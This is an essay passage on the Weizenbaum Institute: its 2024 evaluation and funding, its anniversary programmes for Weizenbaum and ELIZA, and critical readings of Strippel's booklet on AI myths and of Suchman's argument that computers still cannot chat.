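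By 2022 the institute had gone through two outside evaluations, and the evaluators had asked it to give ethical questions and sustainability a firmer place in its research. The Wissenschaftsrat's *Stellungnahme zum Weizenbaum-Institut für die vernetzte Gesellschaft* (2024) records that the focus areas of 2022 were partly a response to this request.

### The 2024 evaluation and permanent funding

The Wissenschaftsrat, or German Science and Humanities Council, advises the federal and state governments on research policy. Berlin asked it in 2022 to evaluate the institute, a working group visited in November 2023, and the Council adopted a favourable statement in April 2024. The Council found the institute's development since 2017 impressive and the quality of its research high, and praised some collaborations between disciplines as very innovative. It also reported that politicians valued the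 institute's advice.

The Council's main reservation was about the institute's direction. It accepted that the research topics would be renewed regularly, but wanted the institute to work out which overarching themes, infrastructures and public projects should define its long-term profile. It urged the institute to plan more than five years ahead and to present itself more clearly as an independent institution, so that other researchers would not mistake it for a loose association of its partners.

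The Council's statement does not discuss Joseph Weizenbaum. It mentions self-determination and sustainability as the institute's guiding values without connecting them to him, and it does not suggest his work as a source for the long-term theme it was asking for. A research council has good reason to judge publications, staffing and governance rather than loyalty to a namesake. Still, the question of which tasks people should not give to computers would have been a reasonable candidate for the theme, since it has lasted fifty years and needs several disciplines to answer it.

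The Council also supported permanent funding. So far the institute has relied on successive project grants, which is why everyone working there at the end of 2022 had a temporary contract. Permanent funding was due to begin in September 2025, but an early election and disputes over the federal budget delayed it. In July 2025 the institute secured a final project grant, which runs until October 2027. The federal government pays about 12 million euros a year and Berlin about 1.3 million.

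The next step is an agreement between the federal government, Berlin and Brandenburg. In January 2026 the Senat von Berlin, the state government, sent the state parliament a draft, *Entwurf einer Verwaltungsvereinbarung* (2026), which provides for up to 15 million euros a year. The federal government would pay half, Berlin about 44% and Brandenburg about 6%. Outside experts would evaluate the institute in 2030 and every six years after that. The money depends on the annual budgets, and any of the three governments could withdraw with two years' notice. The institute has been preparing a new research programme for 2028, in which it will keep the research groups but organise the focus areas more flexibly.

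The three governments begin the draft by declaring that digitalisation is advancing unstoppably, then say that Germany needs research to use the potential of digitalisation responsibly, productively and sustainably. Weizenbaum disputed that the advance was unstoppable, because he thought governments and businesses had chosen to depend on computers.

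## How the institute used Weizenbaum in 2023 and 2026

The institute marked the centenary of Weizenbaum's birth in 2023 with a programme called W\100, and 60 years of ELIZA and 50 years of *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 2026 with one called ELIZA60. Some of the activities honoured Weizenbaum, some treated him as a historical figure, and some applied his ideas to current AI. The last group is the best evidence of how much of his argument the institute uses, because it could honour him without acting on his criticism.

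### Ceremonies and history

The institute opened W\100 with a ceremony for invited guests on 10 January 2023, two days after Weizenbaum's hundredth birthday, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Auftaktveranstaltung W\100* (2023). It later released a four-part audio feature with researchers and people who had known him. An online exhibition follows the turning points of his life and includes an ELIZA simulator.

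The historical work was more substantial. Christian Strippel, a researcher at the institute, and Magnus Rust of the University of Basel organised a two-day workshop that November. The programme, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum's Worlds* (2023), lists four presentations on his American years and four on West Germany. Zachary Loeb used Weizenbaum's correspondence with Lewis Mumford to argue that Weizenbaum belonged to a community of critics, whose members often found the role lonely. Weizenbaum's appeals to an "inner voice" suggest that he was more isolated than this.

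Detlef Borchers compared Weizenbaum with his brother, Henry Sherwood, who also had a career in computing. In 1972, in the newspaper *Die Zeit*, Weizenbaum attacked the worship of computers. Four years later, Sherwood publicized his new security company by warning that anybody could tap any computer system.

Martina Heßler addressed the present most directly. Weizenbaum thought it wrong even to compare people with machines, and she asked what we would have to argue about with him now that the two are increasingly entangled.

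The institute's journal also published a centenary special issue on peace, care and the regulation of technology. It included *The Limits of Computation*, which interprets ChatGPT through ELIZA and the 1976 book, and a translation of Pörksen's interview with Weizenbaum.

On 3 September 2026 the institute hosted a book talk and panel on *Inventing ELIZA*, the study based on the recovered source code, with Sarah Ciston and David Berry as the main speakers. The historian Patrick McCray, who had spoken at the 2023 workshop about Weizenbaum's "politics of pessimism", was to give another of the institute's anniversary lectures, *Power, Corruption, and Lies*. The University of Basel's *Media Studies and AI Literacies* (2026) lists the same lecture for 11 November and includes an abstract. McCray places the 1976 book in a period of pessimism about the supposedly inescapable power of large technological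 systems, and considers its influence on debates about what computers and computer scientists should do. That pessimism helps to explain why the book found an audience, but we can't judge from it whether Weizenbaum was right.

### Applying his ideas in 2023

In September 2023 the institute and three partners held a symposium on AI at New York University for alumni of the consortium's institutions. The sessions covered human responsibility, disinformation and the regulation of platforms and algorithms. In Technische Universität Berlin's *Transatlantic symposium "Critical Stances towards AI"* (2023), the organisers asked how to manage the dangers of AI while exploiting its opportunities, and said that such questions brought Weizenbaum to mind. Weizenbaum did write about responsibility, but their question is closer to McCarthy's weighing of harms and benefits.

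A research project called "ELIZA reloaded" studied how generative AI changes knowledge work in programming, science and consulting. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Celebrating Joseph Weizenbaum's 100th Birthday* lists the project but reports no findings. Programming would have been a good test of Weizenbaum's chapter on incomprehensible programs, because researchers could have checked whether programmers understand the code an AI system writes for them.

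The institute's most direct use of the 1976 book was a workshop for 20 people on 13 July 2023. Two days earlier, it had published an interview with the workshop's keynote speaker, Orit Halpern. The workshop programme, *Decisions, Choices & Reasoning in AI*, begins with the book and asks what kinds of decisions AI can make. Hannah Fitsch examined what "decision", "choice" and "reasoning" mean in mathematics, where they lack their usual ethical sense, and whether their use in AI leads to the eclipse of reason that Horkheimer and Weizenbaum feared. Michelle Pfeifer argued that border technologies promoted as reducing discrimination greatly increase it. Corinna Canali spoke about automated moderation of nudity, which she thinks carries on old ideas of obscenity.

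Daniel Stader's talk was the clearest disagreement with Weizenbaum. Stader observed that many people now criticise machine decisions in medicine, the courts and war, but few explain how judgement differs from calculation. He proposed to contrast the two and show that judgement "cannot be and is not replaced" by calculation. In his view, people can use algorithms with more or less prejudice, reflection and transparency, but they still exercise judgement.

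Weizenbaum's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, describes a change he thought was under way, and he also granted that computers can make psychiatric judgements. Stader's position conflicts with both claims. In his view, a judge who passes whatever sentence a program recommends has still made a judgement, if only that the program deserves her trust, and she must answer for it. His position therefore has a practical advantage, because it rules out the excuse that the computer decided.

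It works less well when no official looks at the case. If an office lets a program refuse applications automatically, somebody judged beforehand that the program's criteria were good enough, but nobody considers whether a particular applicant should be an exception. Calculation has not turned into judgement, but the office now uses it for a task that used to require judgement. Weizenbaum's subtitle describes such an office well, even if Stader is right about the concepts.

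The disagreement matters for policy. If machines cannot take judgement away from people, the remaining task is to use algorithms well, and there is less reason to exclude them from certain kinds of work.

### Strippel's booklet

The institute introduced ELIZA60 by asking where the boundary lies between what machines can calculate and what people can answer for. It treats the question most fully in *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence*, a booklet by Strippel for general readers. In May, the institute announced the booklet in *Joseph Weizenbaum and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as the English edition of a German text, in a series with Berlin's state centre for political education.

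Strippel explains Weizenbaum's refusal far more clearly than the institute's mission statement does. He sets out two boundaries, one for social problems, which have no technological fix, and a moral one for tasks such as psychotherapy. He is also more careful than Weizenbaum about the ELIZA effect. He writes that probably nobody believed ELIZA was an intelligent being, though many users apparently felt it understood them.

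Much of the booklet is about current technology, and here Weizenbaum's views are mixed with Strippel's additions and guesses.

| Subject | Weizenbaum's view, according to Strippel | What Strippel adds |
|---|---|---|
| War and borders | Armies will also use any civilian technology | Drones in Ukraine, target selection in Gaza, AI in border control |
| Ecology | Technology alone cannot save us from climate change; people must resist greed | Mining of lithium, tin and coltan; electricity and water for AI |
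| Social power | The computer is a conservative force | Biased images and lending decisions; badly paid data work |
| AI leaders | Researchers who made grand predictions were an "artificial intelligentsia" | A guess that he would now include Sam Altman, Ray Kurzweil and Geoffrey Hinton |
| Generative AI | People should weigh concrete benefits against possible risks | A guess that he would have advised against developing it further |

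The additions are mostly reasonable. Data workers label and check the material AI systems learn from, and Strippel reports that the company Samasource pays them about two US dollars an hour in Kenya, Pakistan and India. This fits Weizenbaum's view that computers reinforce existing power, though Strippel attributes no opinion about data work to Weizenbaum. At borders, authorities use AI to classify travellers as risks and to process asylum applications, often in ways that would be illegal elsewhere. The lawyer Petra Molnar calls borders "technological testing grounds" because companies can try out products there before adapting them for other uses. Ecology has the weakest link to AI. Strippel concedes that the damage from mining comes from computers in general, and by his figures an electric car needs thousands of times as much lithium as a smartphone.

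Strippel marks both guesses with "probably" or "likely". The one about Hinton is doubtful. Hinton left Google in 2023 because he thought AI was becoming an existential threat, and quitting over the dangers of one's own field is roughly what Weizenbaum asked of his colleagues. The guess about generative AI is more plausible, since Weizenbaum opposed speech recognition for its side effects. But Strippel makes the choice look too easy when he asks whether to risk democracy just for texts and images "at the touch of a button". People also use these models to write software and understand a diagnosis, and anyone weighing benefits against risks has to count those uses.

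The institute did not always connect its work on these subjects with the anniversary. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Events*, the institute held a forum on data workers and a conference on generative AI in June 2026, but advertised neither as part of ELIZA60. ELIZA60 did include a November talk by the media theorist Sarah Sharma about feminism and large technology companies. The announcement of the talk, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Insufferable Tools* (2026), mentions ELIZA only in the anniversary's title and does not mention Weizenbaum.

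### The guiding questions, applied to a therapy chatbot

Strippel ends his argument with three sets of questions that readers can ask about any AI system. One set, on the "image of man", concerns how the system's promoters portray people, for example as users the system supports or as slow, error-prone rivals. He worries that people will start to measure themselves against machines. He says parcel couriers already work faster because they fear robots will replace them, though he gives no figures.

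The questions on instrumental thinking are whether the problem is technical or social, whether AI removes its causes, and what new problems AI creates. The questions on social inequalities are who benefits, who decides, and whom the system exploits, monitors or puts out of work.

Therabot, the chatbot from the 2025 therapy trial, is a good test case, though the result is mixed on the image of man. Staff monitored the conversations, so the program did not simply take a therapist's place. But the researchers compared participants' bond with it to the usual bond with a human therapist, and Weizenbaum considered this kind of competition between people and computers absurd.

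Therabot responds to a largely social problem, the shortage of therapists for people with depression. It does not reduce that shortage, and a health service might even use it as a reason not to hire more therapists, much as the banks Weizenbaum described used computers to avoid reorganising. Still, people improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list, and that benefits them even if the shortage continues.

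Asking about causes can lead us to undervalue this kind of relief, as it also does in Strippel's own example of automatically filtering hate speech. He is right that deleting abuse does not stop people from hating, but it does spare the victims from reading it.

People who would otherwise get no treatment have the most to gain from the chatbot. But it could also increase inequality if wealthier patients see a therapist while everyone else has to make do with a program. The trial cannot show whether this will happen, because that depends on whether hospitals and insurers offer the chatbot alongside human therapy or instead of it. Patients also have reason to ask who can read what they type.

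If Therabot worked perfectly, left nobody worse off and was free to all, it would pass most of Strippel's test, but Weizenbaum would still object to it. None of Strippel's three sets of questions covers whether people should keep a task for themselves even if a machine does it well. Strippel describes this moral boundary accurately earlier in the booklet but leaves it out of the questions, where he could have added it as a fourth set.

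### "Weak AI" and the failed predictions

Strippel also writes that only "weak AI" exists so far, meaning systems limited to specific tasks, and he counts chatbots among them. This was no longer a good description in 2026. The same model can write software, prove a theorem, translate a contract and discuss a poem, so "chatting" now covers almost any task people can put into words. Strippel defines strong AI as AI that can think and learn independently. Current models come much closer to that than to his description of weak AI, although they usually stop learning from experience once their training ends. If strong AI also has to be conscious, these abilities do not show that it exists.

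His argument is stronger on the early predictions, none of which, he says, has come true. By his account, McCarthy and his colleagues announced in 1955 that they could find out within two months how to make computers improve themselves and solve problems reserved for humans. In the late 1960s Herbert Simon expected that computers would soon simulate everybody's behaviour. Minsky predicted in 1970 that a superintelligence would take control in less than ten years, and in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected that people would soon upload their minds to computers.

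All of them were wrong about the timing, and nobody has uploaded a mind. But much of what McCarthy predicted has come true, decades later than he expected. Computers now solve many problems once reserved for humans, and they write much of the code that AI companies use to develop new models. The missed dates give us good reason to distrust the next date an AI company announces, but not to assume that the event will never happen.

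The guiding questions apply whether AI is weak or strong, and most become more urgent as it grows stronger. The mistake could still mislead readers by giving them the kind of comfort Weizenbaum distrusted.

### Suchman on why computers cannot chat

In August 2025 the institute's journal invited papers for an issue on ELIZA's legacy, edited by Strippel and Rust. The call, *Special Issue "Celebrating 60 Years of ELIZA?"* (Weizenbaum Institute, 2025), suggested topics such as the commercialisation and gendering of AI and people's habit of treating it as human. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, which the journal published in October 2026, Suchman (2026) argues that machines still cannot hold a conversation, despite all the changes in technology since ELIZA.

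Lucy Suchman, of Lancaster University in England, has written about communication between people and machines since the 1980s. Her argument starts from the idea that people reach an understanding together, as they go along, using whatever the situation offers. For example, if a dinner guest says "It's getting late" and the host glances at the wine bottle, the two of them work out whether the guest is leaving or staying for another glass, and the guest may not have decided before speaking.

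A computer can work only with what reaches it as digital input. Suchman calls this the "computational sensorium", and in *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021) she traces the idea to Claude Shannon's 1949 mathematical theory of communication. She argues that the abilities people need for conversation cannot be reduced to such input. If so, a program would still lack those abilities even if it were better written or had a camera pointed at the wine bottle.

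The argument's weak point is its inference that chatbots cannot chat because their input is digital. Two friends who text each other also exchange only digital characters, yet they are chatting. When one of them misunderstands, the other can tell from the reply and explain. Current chatbots also clear up misunderstandings by asking which of two meanings the user meant, accepting corrections and returning to the earlier point.

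Eisenmann and colleagues show that ELIZA left almost all the work of making sense of the conversation to its users. Today's chatbots do part of that work. Researchers could measure how much by counting how often users and chatbots each notice a misunderstanding and clear it up.

Suchman could reply that the two friends share a world outside their messages. They have eaten together, and each can hold the other to a promise. This difference between the participants helps explain why a message from a friend means more to us than the same words from a program, but it does not show that the program fails at conversation. If no exchange could count as evidence that a computer can chat, then no fact could disprove her claim, which is the same fault Greenberger found in the AI researchers of the 1970s.

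Suchman's claim is also about what machines cannot do, the part of the critique that Weizenbaum came to rely on least. She wants to explain how these systems operate and to draw attention to the people and economic interests responsible for their effects, and this practical aim does not depend on her claim about machines. A company should be held responsible for what its chatbot tells a suicidal user, whether or not the exchange was a real conversation.
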